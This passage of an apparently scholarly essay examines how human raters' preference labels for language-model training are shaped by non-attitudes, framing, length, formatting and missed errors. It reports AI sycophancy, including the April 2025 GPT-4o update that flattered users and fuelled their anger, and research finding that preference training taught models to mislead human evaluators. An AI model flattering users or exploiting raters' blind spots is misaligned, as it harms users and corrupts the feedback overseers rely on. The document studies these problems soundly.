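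These experiments were small, and the participants compared paths in a game whose scoring they knew. The researchers point out that their standards mostly coincide when a language model gives a single answer, so the results can't show how many raters would switch to the blunt answer if the button were labeled "more accurate" instead of "better". A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to groups that see the same pairs of answers but different button labels, with some pairs in which the more attractive answer has a known error. If the groups chose the same answers, the developer would have reason to suspect that raters were ignoring the wording.

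Raters may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people answered differently when they believed their choices would shape a learning system, and sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm they wanted it to follow. A rater who thinks chatbots sound too cold might choose the polished answer for its sympathy, despite knowing the blunt one is more accurate. If the button read "This one is more accurate", that choice would be false as a report about warfarin, although the rater meant it as advice on how chatbots should talk to patients.

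## Labels given without a settled opinion

Every rater described so far had something to express, if only a liking for one of the answers. But when a user types "Hello", a rater may have to compare "Hi there! How can I help you today?" with "Hello! What can I do for you?" Many raters won't care which greeting the user gets. They still have to click on one, and the label looks like any other.

### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

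In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same survey questions months apart often gave answers that were barely related. Many of them seemed to have no stable opinion on several political issues. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change its results greatly, but comparison tasks often don't have one.

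Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether raters' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to pool them. Comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract political question, though, and they accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more worried about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

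Even a rater who has a preference may have formed it only when asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Some of the evidence comes from gambling experiments he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, in which people often chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. A rater might similarly choose the blunt answer about warfarin when the two are side by side but score the polished one higher when rating each alone. Neither result would count as the rater's real preference any more than the other.

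For questions of fact, however, forming an opinion on the spot is not a problem. Few people have a settled view about 121 times 11, but most can work it out, and courts prefer jurors who arrive without an opinion. Condorcet's theorem requires raters to be right more often than not, but it doesn't matter how recently they formed their opinions. Raters who judge an answer about warfarin on the spot can meet that condition if they rely on the evidence about bleeding, but not if they choose the answer with neater headings.

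Raters with settled opinions may still understand a criterion differently, as they can with "better". In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each could repeat their own choices every week for a year, so retesting them would not reveal the difference. A developer would have to interview them about what "helpful" means or compare how groups of raters respond to many items.

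### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable responses in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Neither dataset consists of pairwise choices, and the PluriHarms participants didn't rate answers. Ghafouri's team chose them because raters in the better-known comparison datasets were rarely asked about the same item twice.

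The team proposes four checks on a rater's consistency:

- whether the rater responds in the same way to the same item at different times
- whether the response survives a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone
- whether it survives a change in the order of the answers
- whether the rater takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value

For choices between two answers, the first three checks measure the share of repeated items on which the rater chose the same answer. A rater who picks at random would score about 0.5. For scores out of 100, the team counts two responses as consistent if they fall within a set distance of each other, usually 15 points.

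In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which one rater scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. The researchers sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Example | One rater's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
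| Constructed preference | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask the question better, and interpret the response with caution |
| Measurement artefact, such as a misread answer | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, here not fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

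These proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at responses that had already proved unstable. The sorting also depended on their own view of what people could plausibly care about. They couldn't think of a real preference about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

A person's score for an answer may change even if their opinion of it doesn't. PRISM participants rated up to four answers together, so the same greeting might deserve 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three better ones. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that a slider also adds some noise to each person's ratings because it takes more thought than a simple choice.

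Unstable scores also don't show how often a rater's choices would change. The rater who gave the reply about Kanye West 87 and then 54 would have chosen it both times over a reply they scored 30. But if a rater scores two replies only three points apart, a five-point change in either score could reverse the choice.

The study also gives broader figures for PRISM, which are harder to interpret. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items, or 20%, yet the typical rater's share of conflicting scores was 56%. An appendix gives a rate of 55% for a pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. If that pool includes different answers to the same prompt, as its size suggests, a careful rater should produce many of those differences.

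### Equivalent requests and inconsistent raters

No PluriHarms participant rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each rater's scores for seven pairs of similar requests. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons. But the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they considered correct.

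The three pairs they judged equivalent are a better test. Raters scored the two requests in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown.

A single researcher on Ghafouri's team judged these requests equivalent, and other people might not agree about all of them. The PluriHarms team had also used a language model to write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and allowed up to two versions into the final set. Some similar requests may therefore be versions that the team intended to differ in harm.

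The study's most widely applicable claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures depend on another measure of inconsistency. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or child harm. The researchers then divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the average variance of equally large random sets of that rater's scores. If a rater's privacy scores have a variance of 300 and the random sets average 600, the ratio is 0.5. A lower ratio counts as greater consistency, and a ratio of 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as in a random set.

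The ratio is a questionable measure of whether someone has a stable opinion. Requests about the same theme can range from innocent to dangerous, so a rater who carefully distinguishes them may get a high ratio, while a rater who gives a harm rating of 95 to anything that mentions children gets a low ratio. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters also gave higher harm ratings.

Panel raters who were more consistent than the median gave ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the rest. If the two groups are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

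To test the effect on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and classified it by majority, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from everyone, leaving out the less consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 classifications, or 11.3%. Leaving out the more consistent half changed 11. The published figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%.

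Even 11.3% is probably higher than the rate in an ordinary dataset, because the PluriHarms team deliberately drew nearly two thirds of its requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can reverse a majority. The result shows that filtering out raters can change a panel's verdict on borderline requests, but it doesn't show which verdict was correct. Ghafouri's team leaves open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

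### Asking raters to choose again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons this difference could be chance. Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so some who changed their judgment may have become indifferent rather than come to prefer the other answer.

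Leaving ties aside, very different raters could produce a repeat rate of 68%. Suppose that each rater has an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer for every pair. The probability of making the same choice twice is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Now suppose that raters have a firm opinion on 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest. They repeat their choices on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 36% plus 32%, or 68%. In the first case, every label carries some information about what the rater prefers, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it can be reasonable to train on such weak preferences. In the second case, most labels reflect non-attitudes. Asking twice does not distinguish these cases, but asking each rater about the same pair five or six times would help.

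People can also give inconsistent answers within a single sitting. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years for *PRISM-X*. The participants talked to four models at a time, then ranked them and scored them on a slider. The model they ranked first matched the one they scored highest only 68.8% of the time. This resembles the reversals in the gambling experiments, although careless use of the slider could have the same effect.

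The same people's general wishes seemed much more stable. When they were shown what they had written in 2023 about how a chatbot should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people easily agree with their own words, and nearly half made changes when given the chance.

People sometimes defend choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one when asking for an explanation. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate" when it was shown as their choice.

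This is a reason to be careful about treating a rater's written explanation as evidence of why they chose an answer, since people can write a convincing explanation for the opposite choice. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants could no longer see the two answers together, and some of their explanations described the answer they had actually chosen.

### Random choices and shared cues

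Labels from raters without an opinion can either slow a majority down or mislead it, depending on what determines their clicks. A rater who picks at random has a competence of one half. If a share *u* of the panel does this and everyone else has competence *p*, the panel's average competence is

½ + (1 − *u*)(*p* − ½).

Average competence remains above one half as long as *p* does and at least one rater has an opinion. The random votes favour neither answer on average, so the majority of a large enough panel will still be right. But the panel must be about 1/(1 − *u*)² times as large to be equally reliable. For example, 25 raters with a competence of 0.7 reach the correct verdict about 98% of the time. If half the raters answer at random instead, average competence falls to 0.6, and the developer needs about 100 raters for the same reliability.

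The outcome is much worse if raters without an opinion all follow the same cue. Suppose 30% of raters click on whichever answer is on the left, the other 70% each have a 0.7 chance of picking the correct answer, and everyone sees the answers in the same positions. When the correct answer is on the left, it gets 79% of the vote on average. When it is on the right, it gets only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so a panel of 101 picks it about 42% of the time and a panel of 1,001 about 26%.

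If half the correct answers are on the left, these raters are right in 64% of their choices overall. They would also be right in 64% if the careless 30% tossed coins, but then a panel of 101 would almost always be right about each pair. So a developer who measures only raters' average accuracy can't tell whether adding raters will help.

A developer can easily remedy the effect of position by shuffling the answers separately for each rater, so that raters who always click on the left are in effect choosing at random. Kirk and colleagues shuffled their four models in this way, and the effect of position was small anyway. People gave the top rank to the model in the last position 28.6% of the time, when chance would give 25%.

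A developer can't shuffle the wording of the answers, because the wording is part of what raters are comparing. If a sympathetic opening sways raters who have no opinion about warfarin, it sways them toward the same answer every time. Two pairs of requests in the PluriHarms data show that individual raters' inconsistencies can cancel out or add up. The requests in one pair asked in different words how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. About 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but some rated the first higher and others the second, and the averages were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3). A similar share, 24%, scored the two reactor requests more than 30 points apart, but those averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the reactor requests were equivalent, their wording shifted scores mainly in one direction, and a larger panel would have measured that shift more precisely.

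Wu similarly argues that pooling can deal with random noise but not with preferences shaped by framing and context. In one of Wu's tests, reversing a random 30% of the training labels changed a small reward model's choice on 20% of test pairs, while reversing the 30% for which the model's scores were closest changed its choice on 40%. The difference matters if raters are also least likely to have a settled opinion on close comparisons.

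Estimating how reliable each rater is and giving careless raters less weight may not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of response need different treatment: a developer should discard a non-attitude but may only need to ask a better question to get a useful preference. Weighting raters can also fail when a cue affects most of the panel. The raters who follow the cue agree with one another, so a method that measures reliability by agreement may give them more weight.

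Ghafouri's team found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which counts against the reply that unstable raters are simply not paying attention. Neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted the inconsistency well, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by recruiting a different kind of person.

### Why consistency is not enough

Repeated comparisons can reveal that a rater is not very competent. Suppose a rater has a probability *p* of choosing the correct answer to a given pair, and chooses afresh each time. The probability of making the same choice twice is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)². If a rater's average repeat rate across many pairs is *r*, it follows that the rater's average competence is at most

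½(1 + √(2*r* − 1)).

A repeat rate of 0.68 means that average competence is at most 0.8. Raters who remember their earlier choices may be less competent than their repeat rate suggests.

A rater's consistency does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy. A rater who always picks the polished but worse answer about warfarin has a perfect repeat rate and is wrong every time. Someone who reliably prefers cheerful openings to neutral ones is just as consistent, without being right or wrong about anything except perhaps their own taste.

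Pooled preferences can also be very stable. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared different placements of advertisements in chatbot answers. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the overall preferences from each half. Reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they did not. A developer can rely on these estimates to learn which placements such people like, but reliability would be equally high if everyone liked the placements that misled them most.

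Consistent raters may not share an understanding of the question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two answers were. Their judgments were stable when they saw a pair again after a long delay with the order reversed. Yet different people agreed only weakly about how similar the answers were in meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329), and agreed more about similarity of form (0.606). Each person may have had a clear and lasting idea of when two answers mean the same thing, but a different idea from other people's, just as raters can have stable but different ideas of "helpful".

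## What moves a rater's choice besides correctness

The polished answer about warfarin can win a comparison in three ways despite its false assurance about ibuprofen. Some raters notice the error but choose the answer anyway because they care more about its explanation or its sympathy. Some never notice the error, perhaps because they skimmed that paragraph. Others consider whether the advice is sound and decide that it is because the answer is long, orderly and confidently worded. Raters in the last two groups are mistaken about a fact, but those in the first are not, even if we disagree with their priorities.

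All these raters leave the same label, but they would respond differently to a correction. Suppose a share *n* of the panel notices the error, a share *k* of those raters chooses the polished answer anyway, and a share *m* of everyone else chooses it. Its share of the vote is then

*nk* + (1 − *n*)*m*.

If 40% of raters notice the error and a quarter of them choose the polished answer anyway, while 80% of those who miss the error choose it, the answer gets 10% plus 48%, or 58% of the vote. It would also get 58% if every rater noticed the error and 58% chose the answer anyway. Pointing out the error beforehand would change nothing in the second panel, but it would cut the vote to about 25% in the first if the raters who had missed the error then behaved like those who noticed it unaided. An attractive style can raise the vote by giving raters who notice the error something to weigh against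 it and by pleasing those who miss it. It may also raise the vote by making the error harder to spot.

### Early evidence on tone, length and agreement

By 2023 researchers had evidence that an answer's style affects what people believe about it as well as how much they like it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked people to mark the errors in them. People preferred the more assertive answers, and assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but underweighted factual mistakes and inconsistency.

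Sharma and co-authors studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose, and that people sometimes preferred a persuasive false answer to a true one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and co-authors found that longer answers tended to win in preference datasets. Wen and co-authors showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that human evaluators approved wrong answers more often after the model had undergone preference training. This result is the most worrying because it suggests that training on people's choices can make a model's errors harder for people to catch.

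### Length and formatting in ordinary votes

More recent studies use far more votes. Compar:IA is a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous models, as on Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which one answer won. They measured only the text visible when the visitor voted, and they controlled for which model wrote each answer, so that bold type would not look popular just because good models use it often.

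Each feature had a modest association with winning. After controlling for the other features of length, formatting and language, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, that raises its chance from 50% to about 53%. The odds were 16.8% higher for an answer with a vocabulary one standard deviation more varied, and 8.3% higher for one that was one standard deviation longer. A model that included all these features and the identity of both chatbots picked the winner in only 64% of votes, so much of what affected people's choices was not in the model.

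A small effect on each vote can decide a large panel's verdict. If 1,001 people judged the same pair, and each had a 52.6% chance of choosing the answer with more bold text, that answer would win the majority about 95% of the time.

Bold text mattered more on some subjects than on others. When Zilinskas and colleagues considered formatting alone, one standard deviation more bold text went with 36% higher odds of a response being chosen on health questions, compared with 22% across all subjects. They found no clear association for translation requests. The association was also much weaker when visitors had exchanged several messages with the models before voting (7% higher odds, against 30% after a single message). People may grow less impressed by bold text as they read more, but visitors chose whether to continue, and those who did may differ in other ways.

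Length stands out more clearly in the PRISM ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared 29,347 answers that 1,396 participants had scored out of 100. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation more length was associated with 5.6 more points, the largest association of any feature they measured. Relevance to the prompt was second, at 3.7 points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and language typical of refusals with 2.1 fewer. Before the conversations, the same participants had rated the importance of "factual and informative" answers at 89 out of 100 on average. Nobody had asked them about length, though some mentioned it themselves. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

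Raters' preferences also vary between datasets. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, had a language model describe each difference, and tested which ones predicted people's choices, holding length constant. On Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points, although the team estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked.

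Some of these preferences would favour an overconfident answer. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. On Reddit, definitive and unqualified answers gained 8 points. An answer that admits doubt may be less useful, but it may also be more accurate. We can't tell which from this analysis, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. They expected correctness to dominate people's choices on those questions, and their method was unlikely to detect it.

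None of these studies can show that people choose an answer because of its length or formatting. A longer answer usually contains more information, and a model that organises its answers well may also reason well. Separating the effects of style and substance requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other constant.

### Rewriting one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* attempted this by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as its length, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Raters compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should have affected both. For each of the four features below, three people recruited online judged each of 100 pairs, and the paper used the majority's choice.

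| Feature exaggerated | How often the majority chose that version | Agreement among the three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and other structure | About 90% | 81% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | 74% |
| Length, without new information | 34% | 72% |
| Technical jargon | 21% | 77% |

People mostly rejected padding and jargon. Longer answers tend to win in ordinary data, but there the extra words usually add content. In a sample of existing training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54% of the time, perhaps because technical terms tend to come with technical knowledge. Once the rewriting removed that advantage, jargon made an answer less likely to be chosen. Much of the apparent preference for length and technical language is therefore probably a preference for the content and knowledge that usually come with them.

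Participants still preferred structure after the rewriting, so the preference seems to be for structure itself. But the instructions had told them to pay close attention to formatting, which may have made them notice it more.

The researchers measured agreement by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds, after leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people tossing fair coins would score 75% on this measure, so the raters agreed about flattery or padding no more than they would have by chance. The even result for flattery doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was indifferent, since half the public might enjoy having a chatbot agree with them while the other half finds it irritating.

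The experiment also doesn't show whether raters would choose a false answer over a true one because of its style. The researchers tried to keep the content the same, so the two versions weren't meant to differ in accuracy. To test flattery, they used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, so a rater who likes to hear that it is lazy has made no obvious mistake.

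### When style changes what looks accurate

A rater who can't check a fact has to rely on other cues. Chen and colleagues describe this with the lens model, a psychological theory that people judge qualities they can't observe by cues they can, as a buyer might judge a used car by its paintwork. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated their favourite answer on seven attributes, so the researchers could check which measurable features went with higher ratings for factuality.

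Raters tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, though the association was small (0.09 on a standardised scale, and 0.16 when the researchers looked at the answer alone instead of comparing it with its rivals). The density of numbers and proper names, which the researchers used as a rough sign of factual content, had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01), so length seems to have mattered more to raters than specificity.

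This suggests a mistake but doesn't prove one. Nobody checked whether the longer answers were more accurate. The survey item combined "factual" with "informative", and a long answer may well be more informative. Participants also gave these ratings after choosing their favourite answer, so they may have rated it highly on everything because they already liked it. Hosking and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they varied how assertive the answers were and found that people marked errors differently.

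A cue such as polish can mislead a whole panel about particular pairs, as a habit of clicking on the left can. If the more polished answer is also the more accurate one in 80% of pairs, raters who always choose it will be right about those pairs and will all be wrong about the other 20%, including the warfarin pair.

Pairs like these also show why asking "Which answer is more accurate?" may not be enough. A rater may set aside a liking for headings, as the question requires, and still choose the polished answer because its headings helped convince them that it is more accurate.

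### Errors that raters miss

Even people whose only task is to find errors find different ones. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same machine-written summaries. In one set, the first marked 176 passages and the second marked 154. The overlap between their marks was 0.20 on a strict measure and 0.34 on a looser one, where 1 means the marks coincide completely. In another set, the scores were 0.11 and 0.28.

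Not every mark is a real error, either. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked a sample of 108 passages that people had marked, some for errors and others for propaganda techniques, and judged only 45% of the marks correct. So when one person finds an error and another doesn't, we can't assume that the second missed something. The same caution applies to the study of medication advice, in which the expert found errors in more of the chatbot's answers than the advanced evaluator did.

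A majority vote also makes poor use of what only a few raters notice. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing the false assurance about ibuprofen, and that those who notice it reject the polished answer while the rest choose it. Each rater then has a competence of only 0.3, even if nobody began with a false belief about the two drugs. The chance that at least one rater notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but the blunt answer needs three votes to win, and the chance of that is only 16%. Most of the time, someone on the panel notices the danger and is outvoted. If the raters had listed errors instead of choosing an answer, the developer would probably have learned about the danger, along with some supposed errors that turned out not to be errors.

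### Choosing an answer in spite of its faults

Whether raters knowingly choose false answers is much harder to establish. A researcher could test this directly by asking raters to mark the errors in both answers before choosing one, then counting how often they chose an answer they had marked as false. Neither the arena votes nor the rewriting experiments provide such data. The closest evidence concerns harmful requests and conflicts between principles.

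Movva and colleagues found that refusing a user's request lowered an answer's chance of winning on Arena by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature there. In the examples they read, the losing answer had often correctly refused a toxic request while the winner had produced unsafe content. Visitors to Arena write their own requests, so they almost certainly noticed what they were getting, and most of them presumably wanted it. They broke a standard that developers care about but made no factual mistake, and telling them that the content was harmful would probably have changed few votes.

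*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) examines how raters deal with several principles at once. It uses 21 principles that members of the public helped to write for a chatbot, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair of answers in two public safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, complied better with each principle. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or all those that did favoured the same one.

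When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, the human choices agreed most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech usually lost, though no principle won every time. The high rank of rejecting conspiracy theories is encouraging because it is the closest of these to a principle of accuracy, but raters may have disliked such theories as much for being offensive as for being false. The ranking fits comparisons about harm, which these were, and might be very different for requests about medicine or tax.

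Raters went against the principles in 28.9% of the pairs in Anthropic's data where the principles all favored the same answer, and in 14.4% of such pairs in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but some raters may have been following a sensible principle that wasn't among the 21. Others may have misread an answer or clicked on the wrong one, especially when asked to pick the more harmful response. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The measure therefore partly reflects how closely a rater's judgments resemble GPT-4o's.

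A rater who knowingly chooses a flawed answer may be doing what the developer asked. OpenAI, for example, told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data. The developer would be wrong to treat such a label as a judgment that the chosen answer is true.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, users' approval helped make ChatGPT worse. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

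The update used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an additional reward in training. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that adding this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company had not isolated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

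The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the impressions of a few testers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

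The users liked the answers and clicked accordingly. Nothing suggests that they misreported their reactions, so the test may have been quite accurate as a survey of immediate reactions. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. On that account, the company measured the wrong preference, though it measured it correctly.

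Flattery can also hide a factual error from the person rating the answer. If a patient who believes that ibuprofen is harmless asks a chatbot to confirm this, and it does, the patient will see nothing to object to, because the answer repeats the patient's own mistake. A confident style may fool only some readers, but almost everyone who holds a false belief will accept an answer tailored to it. Users' own ratings are therefore least reliable as evidence where a sycophantic model is most likely to be wrong.

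### Expert raters

Hiring experts is the obvious way to reduce missed errors, and it sometimes reduces the influence of style too. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons that 102 researchers made between answers to scientific questions. The raters could open the cited sources. Longer answers had no significant advantage or disadvantage. Raters favoured answers with a wider range of sources (by 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation) and answers with fewer citations overall (by 3.5 points).

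In a second, much smaller dataset, 31 PhD-level annotators compared 169 pairs of answers from two models. The findings about citations were similar, but here length had a large effect. With so few pairs and only two models, this may reflect a peculiarity of those models, but it shows that length can sway even PhD-level annotators. The annotators did penalise answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. That is a real defect, but anyone can find it by looking, so the penalty may reflect the annotators' diligence more than their knowledge of science.

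How a developer identifies experts also matters. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" in a given sentence refers to one person or several, a question that has a right answer. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not, so selecting workers by their own descriptions would not have improved accuracy. Local students with training in the subject reached 80.8%, even though English was their second language. The recruitment site's question about expertise probably did not make clear to the workers that it meant linguistics.

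Greater expertise may also change how people interpret a disagreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where a language model had disagreed with them about whether an answer was relevant. After seeing the model's reasons, they could keep their own verdict, adopt the model's, or accept the model's as a reasonable alternative on a subjective matter. Experts in related topics adopted the model's verdict significantly more often than specialists in the topic itself, who mostly called the difference subjective. By Kornhauser and Sager's test, the less specialised experts were treating their verdicts as judgments that could be mistaken, while the specialists treated theirs more like preferences. The specialists may have been right that relevance has no single correct answer in such cases, or they may have called the difference subjective to avoid changing their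 minds.

### Where ordinary comparisons did well

Visitors to Compar:IA tended to prefer answers with bold type, but they still ranked models in roughly the same order as tests of ability do. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the site's ranking with a broad index of capability that doesn't use people's preferences. For the 38 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. For 32 models with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it was 0.75. The correlation was lower for some other tests, such as 0.41 for a test of scientific programming, though only 12 models could be compared on it.

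The votes must have carried information about ability that was independent of formatting. Highly rated models did tend to format more, but when the researchers adjusted the ranking for formatting, its correlation with the index was still 0.70.

An arena can rank models correctly even when many of its individual votes are wrong. A model's rating combines results from many different questions, and a visitor who misses an error in one answer may catch one in the next, so a model that is usually better can still come out ahead. A reward model doesn't benefit in the same way, because it has to learn which answer is better for each kind of prompt. An arena could rank ten models in the right order even if most of its labels for questions about drug interactions were wrong.

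Raters' individual choices tracked correctness fairly well when they had the means to check it. For *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people each compared 12 pairs of conversations in which an assistant answered a question, and they saw the background information on which a good answer depended. They were asked only which answer was better, but when they chose one, their choice had the higher correctness score in 41 of 57 cases (72%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 82%. A language model assigned the scores, so the result shows that people agreed with an automated judge of correctness, which may have been wrong about some pairs.

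These raters could also call the answers equally good, and did so in the other 39 of the 96 comparisons. If the researchers had forced a choice and those 39 had split evenly, the rate of agreement would have fallen from 72% to about 63%.

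## What a majority or a reward score estimates

When accuracy and style both influence a rater, each comparison label reflects both, and pooling thousands of labels does not separate them. A simple model shows which answer a large panel would favor and how often that answer would be the more accurate one.

### A weighted sum of accuracy and style

Suppose that one of two answers is more accurate by an amount *a*. Let *s* be that answer's lead in style, which is negative if the less accurate answer is the more attractive. A rater gives accuracy a weight *w*<sub>a</sub> and style a weight *w*<sub>s</sub>. Random noise *e*, from tiredness or a misread line, also affects the choice. The rater picks the more accurate answer if

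*w*<sub>a</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>s</sub>*s* + *e* > 0,

and picks the other answer if the sum is negative.

The noise is independent from rater to rater and equally likely to favor either answer, so it cancels out in a large panel. Each rater is more likely than not to choose the more accurate answer if the rest of the sum is positive, and the less accurate answer if it is negative. A large enough panel almost certainly makes the more likely choice. When raters have different weights, the sign of their average weighted sum determines the choice of a large panel, provided that individual raters' sums lie symmetrically around that average. The majority is therefore right only when the weighted accuracy gap is larger than any weighted disadvantage in style.

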